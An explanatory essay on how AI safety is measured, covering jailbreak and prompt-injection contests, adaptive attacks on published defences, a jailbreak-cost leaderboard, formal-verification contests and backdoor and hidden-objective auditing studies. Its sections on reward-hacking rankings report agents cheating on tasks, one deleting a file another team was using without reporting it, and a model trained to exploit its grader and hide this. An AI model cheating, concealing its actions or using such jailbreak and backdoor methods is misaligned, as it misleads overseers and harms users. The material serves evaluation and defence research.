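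Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, but the bound holds only for attackers who are no more skilled or persistent than the contest's entrants. An attacker who starts with the best attacks from the contest will do much better than the 8.5% success rate. Entrants did have more information than most real attackers would, since they saw the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause.

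### Who attacked which model

Sampling error is probably larger than the usual formula gives, because the formula assumes independent attempts and one person's attempts are not independent. With about 21,000 attempts per model on average, the calculated margin is about 0.1 percentage points either way for a rate of 0.5%, and about 0.4 points for a rate of 8.5%. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled entrants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

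Differences in who attacks each model can reverse a ranking. Suppose experts break either of two equally strong models on 5% of attempts, and beginners on 0.5%. If experts make 40% of the attempts on the first model and 10% of those on the second, the measured rates will be 2.3% and 0.95%. The second model will look more than twice as strong.

Entrants chose their own targets, so nothing ensured that each model faced the same mix of entrants. They also chose whether to take part, so Schneier's point that good analysts can find paid work elsewhere applies too. Paying for each break gives entrants a reason to keep attacking a weak model, although prizes for first breaks partly offset that.

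The organisers gave each model a false name, different for each entrant, to keep an entrant's opinion of a company from affecting the choice of target. They listed the models alphabetically by these names, which made the default selection effectively random. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and the number of attackers bore no clear relation to the success rate. This suggests that differences in the number of attackers did not skew the results, but it does not show that the attackers were equally skilled or spent the same time on each model.

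Hiding the models' names makes the comparison fairer but the test of each model weaker, because a real attacker usually knows which product is under attack and can read about its defences. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, designers should assume that attackers have this kind of knowledge. The organisers also turned off extended reasoning in ten of the 13 models, to be fair to models without it, so some of the scores apply to settings that customers may not use.

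A newer contest, held in November, appears on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company opened in December 2026. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 entrants broke any of the models. The 24 ranked models were broken at rates from 0.3% to 11.4%.

| Contest | Entrants | Attempts | Successes | Successes per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent challenge, 2025 | almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | over 62,000 | 3.4% |
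| Indirect injection, published 2026 | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | 3.2% |
| November 2026 | 4,508 | 5.7 million | 157,308 | 2.8% |

The organisers changed the scenarios, and the attackers had more experience and better tools, so the models may have improved even though the overall success rate has hardly changed in twenty months. Success rates are comparable only between models tested under the same rules by the same group of attackers. To measure progress over time, an organiser would have to include some old models in each new contest.

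### Twelve published defences

Contests can also test existing claims. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive attacks on twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded against all twelve, with success rates above 90% for most.

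Two of the defences change only the text the model receives. One marks the trusted parts of the text, and the other repeats the user's request after any untrusted material. The fixed attacks in a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. A third defence used an optimised prompt to stop jailbreaks, and two kinds of automated attack beat it 96% and 98% of the time.

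Designers had mostly tested their defences on old attacks, or on general attack programs that were not adapted to the defence and had little computing power. The defences stopped those attacks. In the earlier formula for a defence's measured score, M = T + G, nearly all of the measured robustness was G, the share of failures that the tests had missed.

Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 human attackers, who succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks had succeeded in none. The contestants found 265 working attacks on the defence that marks trusted text and 178 on the one that repeats the request. Programs also broke the defences, so the verdict on them doesn't depend on one kind of attack.

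Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing the success rates across the twelve defences. They used different benchmarks for different defences, following the original papers, and chose whichever attack seemed most likely to work. They also tested each defence alone, so the results don't show how well a combination would work.

They deliberately gave the attacker a large amount of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence worked, not how hard it was to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day is not secure in the cryptographer's sense. By that standard, probably no current chatbot is secure, and a ranking would place them all equal. But a company that has to release a product may still want to know whether a safeguard takes an hour or a year to defeat.

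### A price for each model

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, started the AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026. It ranks models by the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), describes tests on four leading models, with requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and explosive weapons.

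The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, which combine into more than 100 million different attacks. It drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand. Each combination went through three rounds for each model and each type of harm:

1. The team tried it on eight harmful requests. It went on if it worked on at least four.
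2. The team tried it on 24 new requests. It again had to work on at least half.
3. The team tried it on the full set of 72 requests. If it worked on at least 75% of them, it counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and type of harm.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
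| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The dollar figures in the last column are averages. The team divided its spending on queries by the number of jailbreaks it found, which implies that it spent about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the $58 attack on Grok worked in every domain. The technical report does not support this. It counts any jailbreak that works in at least one domain, and neither the random search nor the expert found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

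An average over 63 finds is not quite what an attacker would pay, because an attacker needs only one. Timm and colleagues therefore also model somebody who works through the attacks in random order, tests each one cheaply on eight requests, tests the promising ones on 103, and stops at the first that proves reliable. The expected cost is

$$\text{cost} = \bar c \times \big[8 + \bar s\,(103-8)\big] \times \frac{N}{\sum_v w_v} \times r$$

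c̄ is the average price of a query, and s̄ is the share of attacks that pass the cheap test, so the bracket is the average number of queries per attack. N is the number of attacks in the pool, and w<sub>v</sub> is the chance that attack v passes both tests, so the fraction is the number of attacks the attacker expects to try. The last factor, r, raises the cost when the successful attacks are near copies of each other, because ten versions of one idea are harder to find by chance than ten different ideas.

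Suppose a query costs 10 cents, a tenth of the attacks pass the cheap test, and the chances w<sub>v</sub> add up to 20 across a pool of 1,000 attacks. The attacker makes an average of 17.5 queries per attack and tries about 50 attacks, which costs about $88. If the successes are similar enough to make r equal to 2, the cost is $175.

The price depends heavily on the formula. For cyberattacks, Grok's price is $24 by simple division, $206 for the modeled attacker, and $954 for one who skips the cheap test. Cyberattacks are Grok's cheapest domain by the first method, but by the other two they are the most expensive of the four domains that have a price. The order of the models is more stable. When Timm and colleagues varied the formula's settings one at a time, Grok was always cheapest, Gemini was next, and the other two were far more expensive.

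### What "more than $14,000" means

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the sum in the formula is zero, so the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues use the rule of three to replace the zero with 3 and get a lower limit of about $14,200.

That number measures the size of the test. Twelve of the 20 combinations of model and domain had no universal jailbreak, and all twelve have the same price, including biology for Grok and Gemini. If the team had tested ten times as many attacks and still found no universal jailbreak, the formula would have given a limit ten times as high for the same safeguards. The leaderboard therefore doesn't show which of its two top models is stronger, or how much stronger either one is than Gemini.

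It is also easy to read too much into the limit. After 1,000 random attacks without a success, the rule of three puts the share that are universal jailbreaks below 0.3%, but a pool of 100 million attacks could still contain 300,000 of them. The technical report states with 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200, but its formula gives the average spend, not the minimum. If 0.3% of the attacks worked, an attacker would need 333 tries on average but would have a 26% chance of finding one that worked within the first 100.

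All the prices assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's toolkit and picks from it at random. They cover the queries but not the labour of building the toolkit or the risk that a company notices and closes the account, so a real attack would cost more. Skill lowers the cost, because a skilled attacker succeeds more often. About one in 56 of the random attacks on Gemini was a universal jailbreak, compared with almost one in two of the expert's.

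The toolkit also contains only fixed attacks, which matters more for the models at the top of the table. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt an attack to the target's answers because they cost too much to run at that scale. They acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which beat Anthropic's classifiers in February 2026, is an adaptive method of this kind. The clean results for Claude and GPT are therefore the kind that Nasr and colleagues found misleading, though FAR.AI describes them far more cautiously than most designers of the twelve defences described their own results.

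The judging program may also have missed some successful attacks. It wrongly flagged only 2.3% of harmless answers, but it missed 23.6% of the harmful ones in a sample that people checked. If it missed that share of the answers to every attack, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology, where it missed a third, even a perfect jailbreak would have failed. The misses can't have been spread that evenly, because the program passed ten biology jailbreaks against an earlier model, Grok 4.3. The counts are probably still too low, but this is unlikely to explain the gap between the models, because human checkers found no successful attacks in 200 answers from earlier Claude and GPT models.

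Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct. A jailbreak counts if the answer is specific and relevant, whether or not the answer would work in a laboratory. The score also counts only attacks, so a model that refused every question about biology would get full marks for doing so.

### The Minimal Standard

Alongside the ranking, FAR.AI published a pass mark, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that no known or easily discovered attack of the listed kinds reliably gets dangerous help from the model. FAR.AI based the standard on defences that other developers already use in their products, such as programs that monitor the model's reasoning and filters on requests and answers.

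A failure is a firm result and means much more than a pass, because somebody has broken the model with a known kind of attack that other companies' models resist. According to the announcement, the clean results are "not a certificate of safety", and Timm and colleagues list what the standard leaves out, including whole classes of jailbreak and every kind of harm they did not test. A failure is also more informative than a pass on the deliberately easy tests in *NESSiE*.

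The 75% threshold is another limitation. An attack that works on 70% of requests doesn't count as universal, though most attackers would be satisfied with it. The team set the threshold so high partly to keep a few badly written requests from skewing the result. Experts had disagreed about whether some of the requests on chemistry and explosives were clearly harmful.

### Ranking models by how often they cheat

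Gray Swan's tracker includes a ranking without any attacker. It measures reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. The ranking uses the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

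OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

This ranking meets more of the conditions for a useful leaderboard than the contests do. Every model gets the same tasks, the tasks do not adapt to the model, and nobody's skill affects the result. A company that wants an agent for routine work, where one more bad run in a hundred does limited damage, needs the average, and the difference between 0.8% and 50.9% should decide which agent it chooses.

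The average is less helpful for rare and serious failures because, as with the two filters, it hides where they occur. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated in one run in 25 in every scenario. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes in its headline the argument that small cases still matter because they indicate how a model will behave when more is at stake. InternetUA cites some support for this, an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. A high score is therefore a warning sign, but a low score does not guarantee that a model will behave well when more is at stake.

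Other measurements of cheating give quite different numbers. In July 2026 AISI reported on five models it had tested on cybersecurity tasks. Claude Mythos Preview tried to cheat in 7.8% of 475 runs and GPT-5.4 in 14.1%, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). The two Anthropic models cheated less often than the three from OpenAI, the reverse of the order at the top of Gray Swan's list, though the models and tasks were different. With 475 runs, each rate has a margin of error of up to about 3 percentage points, so the order of neighbouring models is also uncertain.

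*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found cheating in 37.1% of the successful runs on a set of hacking tasks. Two earlier audits of such tasks had found it in 0.3% of all runs and 3.4% of successful runs. Strict instructions with a warning that cheating meant failure cut the share of runs with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four of the 22 models cheated more when told not to.

### When to use a price or a pass mark

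A rank is enough for a customer who must choose one model and who worries about ordinary errors. It is much less useful to a government that worries about weapons, because an attacker can choose a model too. If several models are capable enough for the purpose, the attacker's cost is the lowest price among them:

$$C = \min_i c_i$$

That price, C, was $58 in July 2026 by FAR.AI's simple averages. If Anthropic or OpenAI had made their safeguards ten times harder to break, they might have kept or improved their rank, but C would have stayed at $58 because only a change to the weakest capable model would have raised it. A pass mark that applies to every developer concentrates effort on the weakest models. It suits attacks with known remedies, since a developer who fails knows what to fix.

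An estimate of the money or time needed to break a model is most useful when somebody has broken it. The details of FAR.AI's formula hardly matter at the bottom of its table, because almost anyone could afford either $58 or $954. AISI could compare the expert time needed to jailbreak two models because its testers had broken both. For a model that nobody has broken, the estimate shows only how much money or time the testers spent. The hours without a success in Anthropic's first classifier bounty have the same limitation.

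The price also applies only to the first person who finds the attack. A universal jailbreak is reusable by definition, so once somebody publishes it, others can use it for free until the company blocks it. A price of $100,000 may therefore be high enough to stop an attacker working alone but far too low to stop a group that can share its findings. To interpret the price, a company needs to know how quickly it would notice an attack and fix the fault. Neither FAR.AI's prices nor Gray Swan's rates include that.

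A pass mark goes out of date because attackers invent new methods and developers can train their models on the old ones. FAR.AI plans to revise the Minimal Standard as both sides improve and to consider adaptive attacks in later versions, so safeguards that pass one year could fail the next.

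## Contests scored by proofs and by planted faults

FAR.AI's pass mark covers only attacks that somebody has already thought of. Two groups of contests avoid this limit. In the first, entrants must prove that no failure exists in a stated set of cases, including cases that nobody has tried. In the second, the organisers hide failures in a system beforehand, so they know how many there are to find. These contests are the best counterexamples to the view that a ranking can't serve a worst-case goal.

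### Proofs in the SAT Competition

A SAT solver takes a logical formula with yes-or-no variables and looks for values that make it true. To check a chip design, engineers write a formula that can be made true exactly when some input makes the chip fail, so the chip has no failure if the formula has no solution. A formula with 100 variables has 2<sup>100</sup> possible assignments, about 10<sup>30</sup>, far too many to try one by one.

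A SAT solver looks for values that make a logical formula true. Anyone can check a claimed solution by putting the values into the formula, but a claim that there is no solution used to be much harder to check. Under the general rules of the SAT Competition (2013), the organisers would disqualify a solver for a wrong "no solution" only if another solver proved that a solution existed. If every solver missed the solution, nobody would notice the error. Robert Brummayer, Florian Lonsing and Armin Biere had already tested solvers on random formulas in 2010 and found defects that led to wrong answers.

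In 2013 the SAT Competition began to require, in some tracks, a proof whenever a solver reports that a formula has no solution. Its *Certified UNSAT* (2020) extended the requirement to everyone in the main track. A proof is a list of steps that a simple program can check one at a time. Take a formula with four conditions: *a or b*, *a or not b*, *not a or b*, and *not a or not b*. The solver's first step is "*a* must be true". To check it, the program assumes that *a* is false. The first condition then forces *b* to be true and the second forces it to be false, so the program finds a contradiction and accepts the step. With *a* true, the last two conditions contradict each other in the same way, so the formula has no solution. Real proofs can be enormous, and one that settled a problem about Pythagorean triples in 2016 took up 200 terabytes.

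SAT Competition's *Output Format* (2026) lists several checking programs that entrants could choose from, all of which researchers have proved correct. Users therefore don't have to trust the solver, a complicated program that its designers keep changing to make it faster. Under SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, a wrong answer or a wrong proof disqualifies a solver. The rule also catches a solver that reaches the right answer by a faulty step, which comparing answers would miss.

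Solvers still compete on how many formulas they solve and how fast, as on any leaderboard. This ranking measures average performance, but the proofs provide a worst-case guarantee for each formula, so a solver can't raise its rank with wrong answers.

Proofs slow solvers down. KIT (2026), a university in Karlsruhe, reports that its entry with real-time proof checking did significantly worse in the parallel track, where proofs are optional, but gave extremely high confidence in its results. The entry also used a different underlying solver, so proof checking may not fully explain the worse result. The Pseudo-Boolean Competition, which covers a related kind of problem, runs separate tracks with and without certificates, according to CRIL, the French laboratory that hosts its website.

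### SV-COMP's lopsided points

SV-COMP is an annual contest for verifiers, programs that check whether other programs have a stated property, such as never reading memory they shouldn't. A verifier can answer that the property holds ("safe"), answer that the program violates it, or give up. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, give the points:

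| Answer | If right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | +2 | −32 |
| "Violated" | +1 | −16 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a verifier has probability p of being right when it answers "safe". The answer has a positive expected value if

$$2p-32(1-p)>0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{32}{34}\approx 94.1\%$$

The threshold for "violated" is also 94.1%, because both penalties are 16 times the reward. In general, if a right answer earns G points and a wrong one loses L, a tool should answer only when its confidence exceeds L/(L + G).

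A tool that answered "safe" at exactly 94.1% confidence would be wrong about one time in 17, making it useless for aircraft software. To require 99.9% confidence, the organisers would have to deduct 1,998 points for each wrong "safe". To require an error rate of one in a million, they would have to deduct about two million, and a single mistake would then effectively disqualify the tool, as it does in the SAT Competition.

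The best tools are much more reliable than the scoring requires. In the ranking that counts only "safe" answers about C programs, the winner, UAutomizer, gave about 11,900 such answers and got three wrong, or about one in 4,000. The runner-up, Goblint, gave about 10,700 and got none wrong. By the rule of three, Goblint's error rate on such tasks could be as high as one in 3,600. It could be higher on new programs, because entrants see their results during a training phase and can fix bugs in their tools before the final run.

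Some medallists made more errors. JBMC won the Java category with 13 wrong "safe" answers, and iekke came third in concurrency with 22, along with 44 false alarms. Infer, a bug-finding tool from Meta that nobody actively supported in the contest, scored −131,447 in the largest C category. A program that never answered would have scored zero and ranked far above it. If the leaderboard had counted only correct answers, wrong guesses would not have lowered Infer's score.

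In many categories, a correct "safe" answer earns points only if the verifier also supplies a witness and a separate program, called a validator, confirms it. The witness typically states conditions that hold at particular places in the program being verified. Verifiers get 15 minutes of processor time and validators get five, so the witness has to make checking easier than verifying the program from scratch. The witness formats don't yet cover memory safety, or some programs with arrays or floating-point numbers. In those cases, a "safe" answer only has to match the expected verdict. Even the best validator for "safe" answers wrongly confirmed 11 witnesses, so a confirmed witness is weaker evidence than a SAT proof that has passed a verified checker.

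The caution also leaves many questions unanswered. In the largest category, the best verifier solved 8,053 of 14,375 tasks.

### Verifying neural networks

VNN-COMP, which began in 2020, applies the idea to neural networks. Each task has a network, a set of allowed inputs and a property the output must have for all of them. One of its standard benchmarks, ACAS Xu, contains 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. One property requires that the network never advise that the way is clear when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

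Leading verifiers push a whole range of inputs through the network at once and compute upper and lower limits on each neuron's value. Narrow enough limits on the output prove the property, but the limits are often too wide. For example, suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and a network computes x − x by two separate routes. The answer is always 0, but a verifier that treats the routes as unrelated can only conclude that it lies between −1 and 1. Splitting the range of x in half narrows this to between −0.5 and 0.5. Verifiers keep splitting until they prove the property, find a counterexample or run out of time. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

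In VNN-COMP, a right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so the break-even confidence is 93.75%. Entrants must supply a counterexample for "violated", but they don't have to prove "safe", so the contest can penalise a wrong "safe" only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. This is roughly where the SAT Competition was before 2013. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, call mandatory proofs a longer-term goal.

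The table shows some results from the regular track. The 2025 places come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

| Tool | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Properties proved, 2026 | Counterexamples found, 2026 | Wrong results or missing counterexamples, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
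| Vibecheck | did not enter | 2 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 4 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SobolBox | 7 | 12 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | did not enter | 13 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 tasks in 2026. The last column mixes false claims of safety with faulty counterexamples. Agate's designer attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples, so most of its 955 may not be false claims of safety.

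SobolBox is the most instructive entry because its designer describes its "safe" answers as "high-confidence but unsound". It samples inputs, searches near them for the most extreme outputs, and answers "safe" if none of those outputs breaks the property, so it treats a failed search as a proof. In 2025 it still got credit for 1,122 "safe" answers, the third-highest total and more than PyRAT's 1,074.

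That total depended on a rounding rule. Computers round numbers slightly differently, so a counterexample that works on one machine may narrowly fail on another. When the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth, 382 of SobolBox's "safe" answers changed from right to wrong, bringing its errors to 437. At 150 points each, these errors should have outweighed its 1,057 right answers by about 55,000 points. Yet SobolBox scored 529, against 1,600 for the winner. The organisers add up scaled scores from separate benchmarks, and the published totals imply that a tool can't score below zero on any of them. Once a tool has lost all its points on a benchmark, further wrong answers there don't lower its score.

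In 2026 the organisers stopped counting such borderline counterexamples against other tools. This protects tools that attempted a real proof from being penalised for rounding errors, but it also protects a tool that only guessed "safe" very close to the boundary.

The contest also uses tasks with known answers to catch unsound tools. SAT ReLU consists of small networks built from 100 logical formulas, 50 with solutions and 50 without. In the 2025 version of SoundnessBench, every network had a counterexample deliberately hidden from ordinary attacks, so any "safe" answer probably meant a bug in the verifier. The 2024 paper *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* introduced hidden counterexamples of this kind and reported that they had exposed bugs in leading verifiers.

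### Certified accuracy

Researchers can also use a verifier to rank networks by the share of test photographs for which it proves that no permitted change causes an error. Ladner and colleagues include results for six networks. The verifier α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 photographs per network. If it ran out of time on a photograph, the network may or may not be robust there, so the last column adds those photographs to the certified ones.

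| Data set and limit per colour value | Network | Unaltered photographs right | Certified | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 30.17% |
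| TinyImageNet, 1 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 32.36% |

With a limit of 2, the narrower CIFAR-10 network leads by almost six points in certified accuracy, but the wide one could be more robust, because certified accuracy leaves out robust cases that the verifier couldn't prove. Rankings based on attacks have the opposite problem, since they count failures that the attack missed as robustness. If the verifier is sound, a certified score can understate a network's robustness, and so rank it too low, but can't overstate it, which is the better error for a safety goal.

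However, certified scores are much lower. With a limit of 8, the better network in the table has a certified accuracy of 35.49%, less than half the 73.71% that RobustBench's best network scores under attack, and it gets only 57.19% of unaltered photographs right. Some of the difference arises because training a network so that a verifier can handle it lowers its accuracy, and some may come from failures that the attacks missed.

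Another method, randomised smoothing, scales better. It classifies many copies of a photograph, each with random noise added, and takes a majority vote. Statistics then give a limit within which no change to the photograph can alter the vote, except with a small stated probability. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter used this method to certify 49% of ImageNet photographs, but only against changes no larger in total than moving one colour value halfway across its range. The usual limit for attacks on ImageNet lets every colour value change by 4, which allows a total change about 12 times as large.

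### What the proofs leave out

A proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke WPA2, the standard protection for Wi-Fi, by attacking a step that researchers had proved secure. Their attack made a device reinstall a key it had already used. This contradicted none of the proved properties, because the proofs didn't model how keys are installed.

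The VNN-COMP benchmark closest to chatbot safety is safeNLP, in which small networks classify sentences, for example to recognise when a user is asking whether the chatbot is human. Another program first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which define a point. For each sentence, the benchmark uses the smallest box that contains the points for several rephrasings, and a verifier has to prove that the network classifies every point in the box the same way. The proof does not cover rephrasings that fall outside the box.

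The contest is also limited by the size of its networks. Most have between a few hundred and a few million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The largest has 138 million, but some of its 18 tasks change only one pixel. One benchmark covers vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, and its two networks have at most 76,000 parameters. Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model by current standards, has almost 60 times as many parameters as the contest's largest network and about 100,000 times as many as the vision transformers.

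The choice of tasks also affects what a good score means. VNN-COMP's entrants propose many of the benchmarks and vote on which enter the regular track. The α,β-CROWN team built the two networks in the vision transformer benchmark shallow and narrow because larger ones are hard to verify, then removed most photographs for which an attack had found a counterexample. A high share of proved properties is therefore weak evidence of how many useful properties of real networks anyone could prove. The SAT Competition also filters its tasks by difficulty. Each team in its main track must submit 20 new formulas, at least ten of which must be neither trivial nor too hard for the team's own solver to finish within an hour.

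Some of this is unavoidable, because a contest needs tasks that separate the entrants. The organisers also choose some hard tasks. The 60 tasks in the benchmark built from the six networks in the table above include 18 that were chosen because α,β-CROWN had failed to settle them in 1,000 seconds.

Proofs have held up well when researchers have tested the code they cover. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported, in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, that randomly generated programs had exposed more than 325 previously unknown bugs in compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions. One of the compilers they tested, CompCert, had been partly proved correct. After six years of processor time, they had found no case in which the proved part produced wrong code. The bugs they found in CompCert were in parts that the proof didn't cover.

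### Guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach to AI systems in general. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose three components: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within the model. The guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling it out entirely.

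*Provably Safe Systems*, a 2023 paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, accepts that current verifiers can't handle the largest networks. One option it gives is to prove the safety of a simpler system that controls what the network can do. It argues that AI can do much of the work, because a proof may be very hard to find and still be easy to check. People could then use proofs from an AI that they don't trust, just as they accept a SAT solver's proof without trusting the solver. A result from VNN-COMP gives this some support. Two people built the verifier Vibecheck in two months with an AI coding assistant, and it finished less than 3% behind α,β-CROWN. But this shows only that AI can write a good verifier. Vibecheck does not have to output proofs, so its users still have to trust its code.

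Andrew Dickson replied to such proposals in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that a proof gives strong guarantees about symbols, but its guarantees about the physical world are only as good as the model of that world. The threats people worry about most, such as engineered diseases, depend on biology and human behaviour, and nobody can model these accurately enough or measure their starting conditions precisely enough. He also doubts that AI will solve these problems before it becomes dangerous.

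Faster proof search answers the objection about scale but not Dickson's, because a solver can't prove a property that nobody can state. The approach looks promising where people can write down both the system and the danger, as with a controller with five inputs or a program that must never release a key. It is much less promising for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because nobody has a formula for "harmful", as Rando and colleagues pointed out when they compared photographs with language.

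### Planting faults to estimate the rest

When nobody can write a proof, organisers can still measure how good a search is. In the early 1970s Harlan Mills of IBM proposed planting faults in a program before testing it. Suppose the organisers plant S faults, and the testers find s of them along with n natural ones. If natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the total number of natural faults is about

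$$N \approx n\,\frac{S}{s}$$

If the testers find 40 of 50 planted faults and 60 natural ones, the estimate is 60 × 50/40 = 75 natural faults, of which 15 are still unfound.

The method can even support a claim that no faults exist. Suppose the organisers plant 19 faults, and the testers find all 19 without finding a natural one. If there were one natural fault, and the testers were equally likely to find the 20 faults in any order, the natural one would come last only one time in 20. The testers can therefore reject, with 95% confidence, the idea that a natural fault exists. The rule of three can't support that claim, because it only puts an upper limit on how often a system fails.

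Planted faults also provide a way to estimate d, the chance that a search would expose a weakness if there were one, which open challenges lacked. Suppose a red team finds 18 of 20 planted faults and no natural ones. If d is 90%, a 50% prior probability that the system has no natural fault rises to 91%. With only 20 planted faults, d could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%, which would put the result between 76% and 99%, but few unclaimed prizes come with an estimate as good as that.

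All of this assumes that natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones. In the first example, if the testers find natural faults at half the rate of planted ones, the 60 they found are 40% of a total of 150, so 90 remain instead of 15.

### Trojan contests

A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. A network that reads road signs might work perfectly until somebody puts a particular sticker on a stop sign. Ordinary tests hardly ever contain the trigger, so they almost never reveal the trojan.

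The Trojan Detection Challenge at the 2022 NeurIPS conference gave entrants a collection of image classifiers, some with trojans and some without, and scored how well their detectors told them apart. In another track, entrants built trojans and tried to make them hard to detect. This track was useful because a detector that works only on trojans built without concealment would be little help against a real attacker. Detection also has theoretical limits. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the network's answers will reveal.

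The 2023 challenge moved to language models. Organisers had trained a model to print particular harmful sentences when it received particular secret phrases. Entrants got the sentences and had to find the phrases. Narek Maloyan and colleagues, who took part, report in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) that the best methods recovered only about 16% of the planted phrases, about as many as a simple baseline that sampled random sentences similar to the known examples. Entrants often found other text that made the model print the same sentences. These were real failures but not the planted ones, so removing every trigger found this way would have left most of the trojans in place.

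In 2024 Javier Rando, Francesco Croce and colleagues ran a contest to find backdoors in language models that had been through safety training. They had corrupted the training of five models so that each one obeyed harmful requests that ended with a secret string. Entrants submitted a string for each model, and a program scored how harmful the answers were. The organisers report in *Finding Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Aligned LLMs* that the best entries scored close to the planted strings, but none did better overall.

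Some of the best entries took a shortcut by comparing the five models with each other, since all five came from the same original and each had a different secret string. These entrants compared how the models represented each piece of a word internally, and looked for the secret string among the pieces that differed most. A company that suspects a backdoor in its own model may have no related models to compare it with. The organisers recognised this, and listed methods that don't need a clean comparison model among the problems for future work.

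### Auditing games

A hidden objective is harder to define than a trigger, and it is harder to judge whether someone has found one. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the program that graded its answers during training. For example, the model learned to add chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, because it had read that such graders rewarded this. It also learned not to admit what it was doing. Four teams that didn't know the objective then had three days to look for it.

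Three of the four teams found the planted fault. They had the model's parameters and training data, and they searched the data and examined the concepts active inside the model. The fourth team could only talk to the model, as a customer would, and didn't find the fault. The result is good evidence that access matters, but it gives a very uncertain detection rate. Even if the teams count as independent trials, three successes in four are compatible with any rate from about 19% to 99%. All four teams also searched for the same fault, so the result can't show how well they would find a different one.

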